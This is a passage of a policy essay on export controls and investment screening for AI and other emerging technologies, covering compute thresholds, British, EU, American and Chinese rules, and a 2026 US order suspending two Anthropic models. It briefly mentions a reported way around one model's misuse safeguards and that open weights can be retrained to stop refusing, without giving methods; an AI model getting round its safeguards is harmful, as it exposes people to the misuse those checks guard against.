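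The committee wanted officials to start from a threat instead, asking who was trying to use a technology against American interests and how, and then choosing a response. To take an example that is not the committee's, officials might fear that someone would order the genetic material of a dangerous virus from a commercial supplier. Listing "biotechnology" would hardly help, but requiring suppliers to check their customers and the sequences they order would address the danger more directly and barely affect most biologists.

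The committee accepted that existing forms of protection might suit a very limited set of technologies, such as those used mainly for national security. For research, it put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to restrict the work, and asked funding agencies to decide on any restrictions before awarding a grant.

The argument is convincing for broad headings, but less so for detailed control lists. A threat assessment depends on intelligence about foreign governments' plans, which an exporter cannot see. Someone still has to tell the exporter which products to check, and for physical goods that instruction will often resemble a control-list entry. For example, a machine that makes a millimole of a peptide is easy to describe, even if the threat behind officials' concern is secret.

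The new approach would also face the usual causes of delay. The National Academies wanted three White House councils to lead a government-wide process and review each threat regularly. Agencies would still have to agree with one another, and they would need experts on foreign intentions as well as on technology. Four years later, the White House still publishes a list of critical technologies, but it now plans a more detailed strategy or plan for each area, which is supposed to take account of what competitors do.

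### What has worked so far

Fixed review cycles have a poor record when they are the only change made. The Pentagon missed its four-year goal, replaced it with a two-year goal and missed that too. Updates to the CET list met their two-year target twice before missing it. The EU has done better with its dual-use list, which Hogan Lovells says is updated annually. The international regimes supply much of the text, and the Commission has a legal procedure for adopting it. Even so, the 2025 list incorporated regime decisions from 2024, and the 2026 list incorporated decisions from 2025, as The Brussels Times reported. Under a yearly cycle, a change that everyone supports can still take most of a year to become law.

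The delegated act is the part of the European procedure most worth copying. It reduced the final legal steps to about ten weeks in both 2025 and 2026. Britain is faster: according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, the regulations that ministers laid before Parliament on 3 November 2026 were due to take effect four weeks later. But a fast final step cannot make up for slow decisions before it. The EU could have used a delegated act in 2024 if its governments had already agreed on how to handle the blocked items. Governments also kept delegated acts out of the compulsory part of the investment law, so the procedure is available only where they are willing to give up some control over the details.

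Expiry dates can clear obsolete entries from a list, because a control ends unless someone makes a case for keeping it, but a control can also lapse for other reasons. In January 2020 BIS imposed a one-year American control on software for analysing satellite images, and later renewed it twice. The control then expired only for lack of agreement at Wassenaar, although nobody had shown that the software no longer mattered.

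An expiry date for a whole system of controls has little effect, because no government can risk letting everything lapse. The 1979 law behind both the Pentagon's list and American dual-use export controls expired in August 2001. Presidents kept the rules in force through an emergency order that they renewed every year until Congress passed a new law in 2018. The yearly renewal became a formality and did not lead to a review of individual entries. Expiry dates are therefore most useful for single entries that a government could do without.

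A threshold that rises on a fixed schedule, like the transistor limit in the American chip rules, is a milder version of the same idea. It spares officials from reopening the argument each time, but they have to predict progress correctly. This is especially hard in AI, where developers need less computing power every year to train an equally capable model.

Technical advisory committees can spot an outdated entry early, but this only helps if their members have time and someone acts on their advice. The Pentagon's working groups often had neither. The 50 engineers in its export office were more useful because advising on technology was their job and their answers went straight into licensing decisions. They could also ask outside experts about a particular product, which takes much less effort than rewriting a section of a list. The White House wants agencies to take advice from advisory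 boards but not let them impose requirements on programmes. This keeps responsibility with officials, but it also lets a board point out an obsolete entry for years without anyone having to remove it.

Temporary controls are the fastest remedy. In August 2022, two months before the general chip entry, BIS sent Nvidia and AMD "is informed" letters telling them they needed a licence for their most powerful AI chips. The letters stopped the main suppliers at once while officials finished the entry. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, and competitors and customers may not know exactly what it covers. Unless a published entry follows, they have no text to check a product against.

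The EU has a more open way to act before its common list changes. The Commission publishes all the member states' national lists together, most recently in July 2026. According to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026), other member states may then require licences for the same items without adding them to their own lists. This lets a small country with few technical experts use an entry that French or Dutch officials have drafted. But no country has to do so, and controls can differ between member states until the common list is updated.

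## Describing artificial intelligence in a list

Faster procedures help only if officials can describe what they want to list, which is unusually hard with AI. A quantum computer has qubits that can be counted, whereas an AI model is a single file of numbers that may draft letters, write software and identify vehicles in a photograph. Since 2020, governments have tried describing AI systems by the task they perform, the purpose for which a company develops them, and the amount of computation that went into them. They have also tried naming a whole field and then exempting parts of it.

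### Software for finding objects from above

In January 2020 BIS began to require a licence for one kind of AI software. The entry, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed to Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), covered software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network to analyse satellite images and similar data. Such a network looks for small patterns in an image and combines them into larger ones. The software also had to do all of the following:

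- provide a graphical interface in which the user marks objects, such as vehicles or houses, to produce examples of what the network should and should not find
- adjust the scale, colour and rotation of the positive examples so that they vary less
- train the network on both kinds of example
- find objects in new images by matching their rotational pattern with the pattern in the examples

An analyst could mark a few dozen missile launchers and have a program like this search a whole province for more. An insurer could use the same program to count damaged roofs after a storm.

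An exporter could apply the entry easily, because a program either has each of these features or lacks it. But a developer could avoid the entry by removing any one of them. For example, a developer could replace the graphical interface with typed commands, or drop the rotation matching and instead train the network on many rotated copies of each picture, which is a common technique. The entry also specified a convolutional network. In October 2020, nine months after the rule, Google researchers described the vision transformer, which can recognise images without one.

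The entry reads almost like a description of one product. The temporary class BIS placed it in allows officials to identify an item by its model number. GXP's *DeepObject* (2021), a white paper from a maker of image-analysis software, describes a program that normalises rotation and colour and matches rotation patterns generated from positive examples. BIS may have had this program in mind, but the resemblance does not prove it, and the paper came out a year after the rule. An entry drawn around one product would mostly have burdened its maker, while competitors with a different design could export freely.

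The licence requirement applied to every destination except Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) renewed the one-year control twice, which the temporary class allows only if the United States has proposed the control to an international regime. The pandemic left the Wassenaar members too little time to discuss the proposal, according to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). A third renewal would have required the under secretary in charge of BIS to determine that it served national security or foreign policy. When the control expired in January 2023, the export regulations still covered the software, but no entry described it. Most items in this category need no export licence.

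The proposed wording's failure at Wassenaar is weak evidence against it, because Russia was vetoing additions by the time the members could discuss it properly. Even if they had agreed on an entry, it would soon have needed rewriting, because image analysis was already moving to other kinds of neural network.

### Three purposes in the British rules

Britain's investment rules pay no attention to how a system works. The AI schedule of *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021) defines AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to do three things: perceive its environment through data, interpret data in a way meant to approximate cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. That covers almost any modern AI product. The schedule then narrows the field by purpose. A company counts only if it researches AI,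 or develops or produces something that uses AI, for one of these purposes:

- identifying or tracking objects, people or events
- advanced robotics
- cyber security

Any investor, British or foreign, who wants to acquire more than 25% of such a company needs the government's approval first. A purchase completed without that approval is void, so a cautious lawyer will advise notifying the government in any doubtful case.

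A definition based on purpose goes out of date more slowly than one based on technique. The British schedule covers software that tracks people whether it uses a convolutional network or a transformer, and it has remained usable since January 2022, before ChatGPT existed. But it also covers many harmless products, such as a gardening app that recognises weeds, because the app identifies objects. It may also miss dangerous products, because it defines cyber security as the activities needed to protect networks and their users. Read literally, this excludes a system designed to break into networks, although its developer would probably sell it as a way to test defences, which might bring it within the definition.

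General-purpose language models are the hardest to classify. A developer may have no particular purpose in mind, while its customers use the model for all three listed purposes. The schedule does not specify whether a listed purpose must be the developer's main purpose or can be one of hundreds.

British ministers can limit the damage from gaps in the list because they can also call in deals that nobody had to notify. A list that is too broad burdens companies. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that officials called in 4.4% of the notified acquisitions they reviewed across all sectors in 2025–26. The parties to the other acquisitions had waited for approval of deals that raised no concern worth a detailed look.

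In July 2025 the UK government proposed changes to the AI schedule. It wanted to exclude companies that only use off-the-shelf AI in their own work, and to add some that develop AI systems, for instance to improve the capabilities of AI or speed up computation. Some of the 25 who responded on the subject still found the draft too broad, and some asked for numerical limits on computing power. In its March 2026 reply, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2026), the government promised to concentrate on companies that create or modify AI systems and to exclude routine business use and products licensed from other companies, but it did not promise a numerical limit.

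The change would shift the emphasis from what the AI is for to who makes it. This should help the many companies that only buy AI, but an investor would still have to decide how much adjustment counts as modifying a system. In late September 2026 the changes still needed secondary legislation, as RUSI noted, so the 2021 wording continued to apply.

### Counting the operations

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, looks like a way out of these arguments about purpose. For a language model, a common estimate is six operations for every active parameter and every token. A parameter is one of the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

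6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A developer can estimate both figures before training starts. An inspector can compare the result with the number of chips the developer used and how long they ran.

The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 based an export control on such a count. The rule mainly regulated the worldwide trade in advanced chips, but it also added an entry for models, 4E091. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the entry covered the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, about 30 times the estimate for V3. It defined parameters as any value learned during training, which means the model's weights. BIS had concluded that training compute was a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains.

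The entry applied only to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, because a licence requirement achieves nothing once the weights are public. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones. This dealt sensibly with foreign availability, because the threshold for control would have risen as open models improved, without BIS having to write a new rule each time.

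The control also covered certain weights produced abroad with American technology, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. BIS warned American cloud companies that foreign companies might try to get around the control. A foreign company could ask its American subsidiary to rent computing power to train an advanced model in the United States, and then receive the weights.

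Nobody ever had to comply with the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies 120 days, until the middle of May 2025, before most of it became binding. That month BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the text. BIS confirmed that the rule had "never been enforced". The new administration had objected to the whole framework, so the rescission does not show whether the entry for weights was sound, and nobody knows how well that entry would have worked.

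### The European test for systemic risk

In the European Union's regulation on investment screening, the AI entry in Annex I covers technology and know-how for two groups of general-purpose models and for the systems built on them. One group consists of models with "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act, a law with a different purpose, from which the EU took its numerical threshold. The other consists of models "suitable for the development of space or defence application".

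Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the developer can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below that limit as having systemic risk, using evidence such as test results and the number of users.

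The Commission can change the 10²⁵ limit through a delegated act. Annex I of the investment regulation refers to Article 51 instead of repeating the number, so a new limit should also apply to investment screening. The EU may therefore be able to update this part of the annex without new legislation, which any other change would need.

The condition about space and defence could matter more than the compute threshold. The drafters wrote "suitable", not "intended", and a model that writes software and reads technical drawings is suitable for much defence work. If governments interpret the word this way, they will screen investments in most developers of capable general-purpose models, regardless of training compute. French officials already interpret their own law broadly, so at least some governments will probably interpret "suitable" broadly too.

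The grammar also leaves it unclear whether the condition applies to both the models and the systems built on them, or only to the systems. A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* applies it to both. If it applies only to the systems, every general-purpose model would count.

Borrowing the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model creates another problem. The Act regulates products on the market, so the definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. This spares laboratories regulatory paperwork while they experiment, but those may be the very models a foreign investor wants access to. A&O Shearman expects screening to focus on research and development, and lawmakers probably intended that, but a company could use the borrowed definition to argue that its unreleased models are exempt.

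### What happens to a fixed number

In the 1990s, the American limit on computers repeatedly became too low as ordinary machines surpassed it. A limit on training compute instead becomes too high over time, because developers find better methods and need fewer operations to train an equally capable model. A new model can then fall below the limit even though an equally capable one once exceeded it.

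Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁶/6ᵗ after *t* years.

| Time | Operations needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁶ |
| After 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| After 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| After 3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| After 4 years | 7.7 × 10²² |

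At this rate, the compute needed for the capability falls below the European limit of 10²⁵ after about 15 months. The sixfold figure is an average, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall faster or slower. But even if efficiency only tripled each year, the compute needed for the capability would fall below the limit in just over two years.

BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations 22 months after publishing it. By then, a model as capable as one just above the original limit would have needed only about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU's rules will fall behind by a similar amount before they take effect. The EU published the investment regulation on 26 June 2026, almost 19 months before most of it applies, according to MLex's *Investment screening rules published in EU Official Journal* (2026). A model that needed 10²⁵ operations at publication should be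 matched by one that needs about 6 × 10²³ by then.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. The American entry, which BIS had written for the most advanced models, would therefore have missed most of a leading developer's new ones. The European limit of 10²⁵ may still cover them, because a model below 10²⁶ can be well above that limit.

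Whether officials should lower the limit, and how far, depends on what they want to control. To keep covering a dangerous capability, they would have to divide the limit by six every year, which would also catch a growing number of harmless models from small companies. To cover only the few most advanced models, they would have to keep the limit in line with what the leading developers use, which could mean raising it.

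Training compute also misses some sources of capability. Many models give better answers if they use more compute when answering each question, which happens after training. A small model can also be trained on a large model's answers. Whether the large model's operations count towards the small model's total depends on how the rule defines training compute.

### The case for compute as a first filter

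Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute is easy to quantify, that developers can measure it early, that outsiders can verify it, and that it tends to rise with capability. They accept that it is an imperfect measure of risk, so they want to use it as an initial filter. Regulators would look more closely at any model above the threshold before deciding what its developer must do.

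The most persuasive part of their argument is timing. Officials can't test what a model can do until there is a model to test, and they can't learn how many people use it until after its release. But they can ask for an estimate of its training compute months earlier, before any weights have gone abroad.

Outsiders cannot easily verify how much compute a model used. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. Anyone who relied on those estimates could have wrongly placed a model above a compute limit. Inspectors would need access to the developer's records or to the data centre, which a government can demand at home but seldom abroad.

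Missing a dangerous model is a much worse error for a filter than flagging a harmless one, which a closer look will correct with some extra paperwork. A missed model gets no closer look, and such misses become more common every year as training becomes more efficient. A filter therefore needs a low limit, a mild consequence for crossing it, and a way to bring in models that fall below it. The AI Act provides the last of these by giving the Commission the power to designate models. Under entry 4E091, by contrast, passing 10²⁶ operations was itself enough to require a licence.

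### Purpose and compute in one rule

The American rules on outbound investment come closest to such a filter. They restrict American investment in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. Depending on the technology, investors must notify the Treasury Department or may not invest at all. The limits below took effect in January 2025 and predate the Treasury's 2026 proposal.

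| Test | The investor must notify | The investor may not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the AI system | The design allows for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or the developer intends it for cyber security, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | The design is exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or the developer intends such a use |
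| Training compute | More than 10²³ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences |

A system has to meet only one of the two tests, so each test covers cases the other would miss. A small program that selects targets for artillery may need very little training compute but falls under the ban because of its purpose, while a general-purpose model may have no declared purpose but can still come under the rules because of its compute. The compute limit is lower for biological sequences, such as the genetic code of viruses, because a smaller model may be dangerous in a specialised field.

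The two thresholds also soften the effect of growing efficiency. A capability that needed just over 10²⁵ operations in January 2025 should need about 2.8 × 10²³ in January 2027. Under the compute thresholds alone, an American could then legally invest in the developer but would still have to report the investment. The Treasury would therefore know that such companies were attracting American money and could consider whether to reduce the upper threshold.

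DeepSeek's V3, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, falls between the levels. It would require notification on compute alone, but a ban would depend on what DeepSeek intended it for. This reliance on intent is the weakest part of the rule, because the investor has to make reasonable enquiries but a Chinese developer with a military customer has every reason not to mention it.

### China's list of technologies

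On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including ones involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Because the list covers such a wide range of subjects, much of the controls' reach depends on the exemptions.

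A Chinese company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but one exemption would let it offer the model to foreigners through a website, an app or a programming interface (the connection through which other software sends it requests). A bank in Jakarta that sends questions to a model in Shanghai gets only answers, but if the developer installs the model on the bank's own servers, the weights leave China and someone may copy them.

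This is a reasonable way to keep a technical lead without giving up foreign customers. It does less to prevent misuse, another of the ministry's aims, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only the model's answers. The developer can at least monitor use of a model on its own servers and cut off a suspicious customer. The United States made almost the opposite choice a month later in its rule on remote access to chips.

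The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish many of their models' weights, and a strict licence requirement would have disrupted that practice. These provisions may also encourage publication, because a developer who finds the ordinary licence too slow could release the weights through the simplified procedure. Anyone could then use them, including the people that controls on misuse are meant to stop.

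Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the technologies on the draft list in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The ministry will therefore learn who exports what before it finalizes the wording, whereas BIS in 2018 had to rely mostly on public comments.

In August 2020, while the American government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added an AI entry to its list of restricted exports, covering technology for recommending personalised content. Any sale that included TikTok's recommendation system then needed Chinese approval. BIS, by contrast, exempted such systems from its 2026 rule on remote access. Both decisions make sense, because China was protecting a valuable asset and the United States was looking for military uses.

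### One model under six entries

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations. By the earlier calculation, it is about as capable as a model that needed 10²⁶ operations two years earlier. The company keeps the weights private and sells the model as an office assistant. The model can also find flaws in software and recognise vehicles in satellite images, although the company didn't train it specifically for either task.

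For each entry, the table treats the company as if it were based where that entry would apply to it. It also treats the two abandoned American export controls as if they were in force.

| Entry | Does it cover the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US control on geospatial software, 2020 | No | The company did not design the model for satellite images, and it lacks the required features |
| British AI schedule, 2021 | Unclear | An office assistant has none of the three purposes, but the company may also develop the model for cyber security |
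| US control on model weights, 2025 | No | Training used one thirty-sixth of the limit |
| EU investment regulation, 2026 | Probably | It is below 10²⁵ operations, but arguably suitable for defence work |
| US outbound investment rules, 2025 | Yes, for notification | Training used more than 10²³ operations |
| Chinese draft, 2026 | Probably, if the company deploys it abroad | The draft includes models, but access through an app would stay free |

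A less efficient company might need 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations to reach the same capability. Its model would be no more dangerous than the first, but the American control on weights would cover it, the EU would presume systemic risk, and Americans could not invest in the company if it were Chinese.

If the first company instead publishes its weights, the American control on weights still does not apply, and the Chinese draft would exempt the published model. The investment rules would apply much as before, because they concern the company's work rather than the weights, and a foreign owner could still influence what the company builds next.

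A third change matters most for security. With little extra training, the company adapts its model to track vehicles for a foreign army. The model now clearly has one of the British purposes, and the American outbound rules would prohibit investment in a Chinese company that did this. But neither American export entry would cover the model, because its training compute is still far below 10²⁶ and it does not need the rotation matching that the 2020 entry required. To stop the export, officials would need a rule about the buyer or the use, or an order against the particular model, like the one the Commerce Department used against two Anthropic models in June 2026.

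## Controlling the use of AI instead of the category

A government could restrict how people use a general-purpose model instead of restricting the model itself. Export law has included such controls for decades. In 2026 the United States applied them to AI twice, in June against foreign users of two Anthropic models and in November against Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad.

### The argument for controlling use

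The argument for controlling use is based on the fact that one model can serve harmless and harmful ends. A bank's security team and a gang of thieves may both ask a model to look for flaws in the same payment software and get the same answer. The team will repair the flaw and the gang will exploit it. Because a category describes the model, which is identical in both cases, a control on the category has to stop both groups or neither. On this argument, the control should apply to what the gang does, since only the gang does any harm.

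The conclusion also depends on someone being able to discover the use in time to prevent it. A firm that sells machine tools has a fair chance, because it may negotiate with a customer for months and then deliver to a known address. The developer of a popular AI model may have hundreds of millions of users who expect an answer within seconds.

Suppose ten million people use a model and 100 of them want it for a serious crime. A check that classifies 99% of users correctly would stop 99 of the criminals but also refuse service to about 100,000 harmless people. A government could tolerate missing one criminal if the crime is fraud, but not if the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. When a capability would be dangerous for almost anyone to have, a government has good reason to restrict the capability itself or allow access only to people it has vetted.

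This objection applies only where the model provides help that people cannot get elsewhere. If a weaker model or a textbook gives the same help, restricting one product mostly inconveniences its honest users. Officials who want to restrict a capability therefore have to know what people can already do without it.

### When anyone can download the model

Another objection concerns models whose weights are public. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can read suspicious requests, refuse them and close the account. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy on their own machine, where the developer can't see how it is used, and can retrain it to stop refusing. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control at publication but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply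 them at the right points.

Model weights are a poor starting point for controlling use, because American export rules generally exempt published software and technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have controlled only closed weights. Controlling hardware is more promising, because a very large model needs many expensive chips to serve many users. A company that hosts an open model can also find out who its customers are. Neither approach helps with a small model that runs on a single workstation. Officials' last chance to intervene is then before publication, when nobody has used the model yet and they can judge only its capabilities.

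Controls on the use of AI work only while an intermediary controls access to the model. The developer or a cloud company fills this role for closed models, but many open models can be used without an intermediary.

### What an exporter has to know

The American end-use controls are in Part 744 of the export regulations, and the main European ones are in Articles 4 and 5 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation.

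| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and some drones | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and missiles that can deliver them |
| Military use | Military users and uses in certain countries, but for China only with specified items | Making or maintaining weapons in a country under an arms embargo |
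| Intelligence and surveillance | Military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia | Covert surveillance technology for repression or serious human rights violations |
| Computing | Supercomputers and advanced chip factories in certain countries, and since November 2026 some overseas data centres | None in the common rules |
| Duty of an exporter who knows of such a use | Apply for a licence | Tell the national authority, which decides whether to require a licence |

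These lists of purposes can go out of date too. The EU's military clause mainly covers producing weapons, so it might not apply if a foreign army used a language model to summarise intercepted messages. The surveillance clause might not apply either, because it covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance.

Under American law, an exporter "knows" about a use if it is aware that the use is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to ask. For example, if a customer for image-analysis software gives the address of a missile institute, the exporter has to find out more before shipping. The EU rule applies to exporters that are aware of the use, and member states may extend it to those that only have grounds for suspicion.

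Before shipping a machine, an exporter can often determine what it will be used for. But the user of an AI service can change how they use it from one request to the next, so what the developer learned when the customer signed up may soon be wrong.

A government can supply the missing knowledge itself. In an "is informed" letter, BIS tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports, perhaps because of intelligence the company could not have obtained. EU law also allows national authorities to inform exporters this way. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They usually concern specific customers, and broader public restrictions often follow.

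BIS can issue the letters quickly because few people have to agree to them. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review licence applications. Skipping that approval makes the letters useful in an emergency, but it also means officials with relevant expertise may not see a letter before it goes out.

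### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

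Three days later, at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main requirement was that Anthropic obtain a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story in News Times, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

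"Foreign person" includes anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, even if they are in the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address suggests where a user is, but it cannot distinguish a Canadian in Chicago from an American in the same office. The company therefore switched both models off for every customer. It has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about nationality, so it may be able to obey a similar order more selectively.

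The government had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and it disagreed with Anthropic about how much this mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the problem as grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the problem narrow and said other public models could do the same things without any bypass. The company later tested several of them, including one from a Chinese developer, and reported the same conclusion. If that is right, the order removed one model while comparable ones remained available. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the letter contained no evidence against it.

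Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for that evidence on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They wanted to know whether the worrying capability was unique to one developer, whether unrestricted models with public weights also had it, whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order. If the department cannot answer the first three questions, it does not know whether restricting one model will protect anyone.

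According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick allowed Anthropic on 26 June to resume supplying Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the annex "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable for another four days, until the department lifted the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Bove (2026) described this as the start of a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

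| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A few trusted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | The public | Approved American organisations, with talks on adding others |

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, thus came back first. This order makes sense if the danger lies in the users rather than in the model, because the government knew who would have Mythos 5 but could not know who would have Fable 5. The trusted-partner exception came closest to a control on use, although strictly it depended on who the users were. A hospital or a small software firm that wanted the model for the same defensive work had no obvious way to get onto the annex.

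A control on individual requests brought Fable 5 back. Anthropic trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model answers. The company said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards had found them extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. This is the same trade-off as in the hypothetical check on ten million users, but Anthropic can adjust the classifier without asking anyone's permission or shutting out a whole nationality.

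The order rested partly on a control over use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: the power in Section 1758 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and the end-use control on military intelligence, which applies to certain countries, including China and Russia. But Lutnick applied the order to everyone abroad, whether or not they had ties to military intelligence. Although it took the form of an end-use control, it worked as a ban on two named products. The disruption it caused is therefore weak evidence against controlling use in general, but better evidence against applying such controls to people whose use nobody has examined.

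### Whether an answer is an export

Someone who uses a model over the internet sends a prompt and gets text back, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Whether anything has been exported depends on what the control covers, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

The control could cover the weights, which fit export law best because whoever holds them has the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so this reading would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign staff, possibly including researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

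Export law could also cover a model's dangerous answers. It treats information necessary to develop or use a controlled item as "technology", and a model's instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This reading is closest to the government's worry. But the letter named whole models and, as Mayer Brown points out, did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone make or use.

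The widest reading covers any access at all. But in advisory opinions from 2009 onwards, BIS treated using software on someone else's server as a service, not an export, as long as the user could not download the program and received no code or controlled technology. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the BIS website in June.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might defend the wide reading. The government's best argument probably rests on distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If users can copy much of a model's ability through its answers, then giving them access is arguably a slow way of handing over the technology.

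The essay replies with an older case from the same regulations. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code, the version people write and read, from the object code that a computer runs, but the rule on deemed exports leaves object code out. BIS has also said that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it. The reply is persuasive about current law, but distillation remains a real concern. Because distillation requires many questions, limiting how much one customer may ask would address it better than banning a single prompt.

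Congress was already considering a clearer rule. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to let BIS regulate remote access (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill covers a foreign person who uses a network, including a cloud service, to reach a controlled item in another location (U.S. House of Representatives, *Remote Access Security Act*). It then went to a Senate committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Opponents of the June order argue that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had this power. That is a fair inference, but legislatures also pass laws to remove doubt about powers an agency already has.

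EU law might produce a different result because it counts making software or technology available electronically to someone outside the EU as an export. That wording is broader than the American rule, although a user who gets only the software's answers has arguably not received the software.

An American court may never decide the question for Fable 5. Legion LegalTech, a company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, according to The Next Web (2026). A week later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, which may have left the court with no order to set aside.

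### The November rule on rented computing power

BIS largely avoided this argument in its November 2026 rule on remote computing. The rule requires a licence to export the chip or transfer it within a foreign country if the company knows about the planned rental, so BIS did not have to claim that renting out a computer is an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows the old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it. The rule appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents a chip in a Virginia data centre, because that chip has never been exported.

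The headquarters test for customers covers Macau and every country under an American arms embargo, including China. It also applies to a customer's ultimate parent, so it covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. A company that Chinese founders run from Singapore is not covered unless its ultimate parent is in one of those places. This test is easier to apply than one based on nationality, because a data centre signs contracts with companies and can ask for their ownership records. But owners can restructure a group of companies, so exporters and data centres also have to check for indirect ownership and control.

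Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at a total processing performance of 12 million, summed across one data centre or several operating as a unit. An H100 scores 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. The newer B200 scores about 36,000, so roughly 333 are enough.

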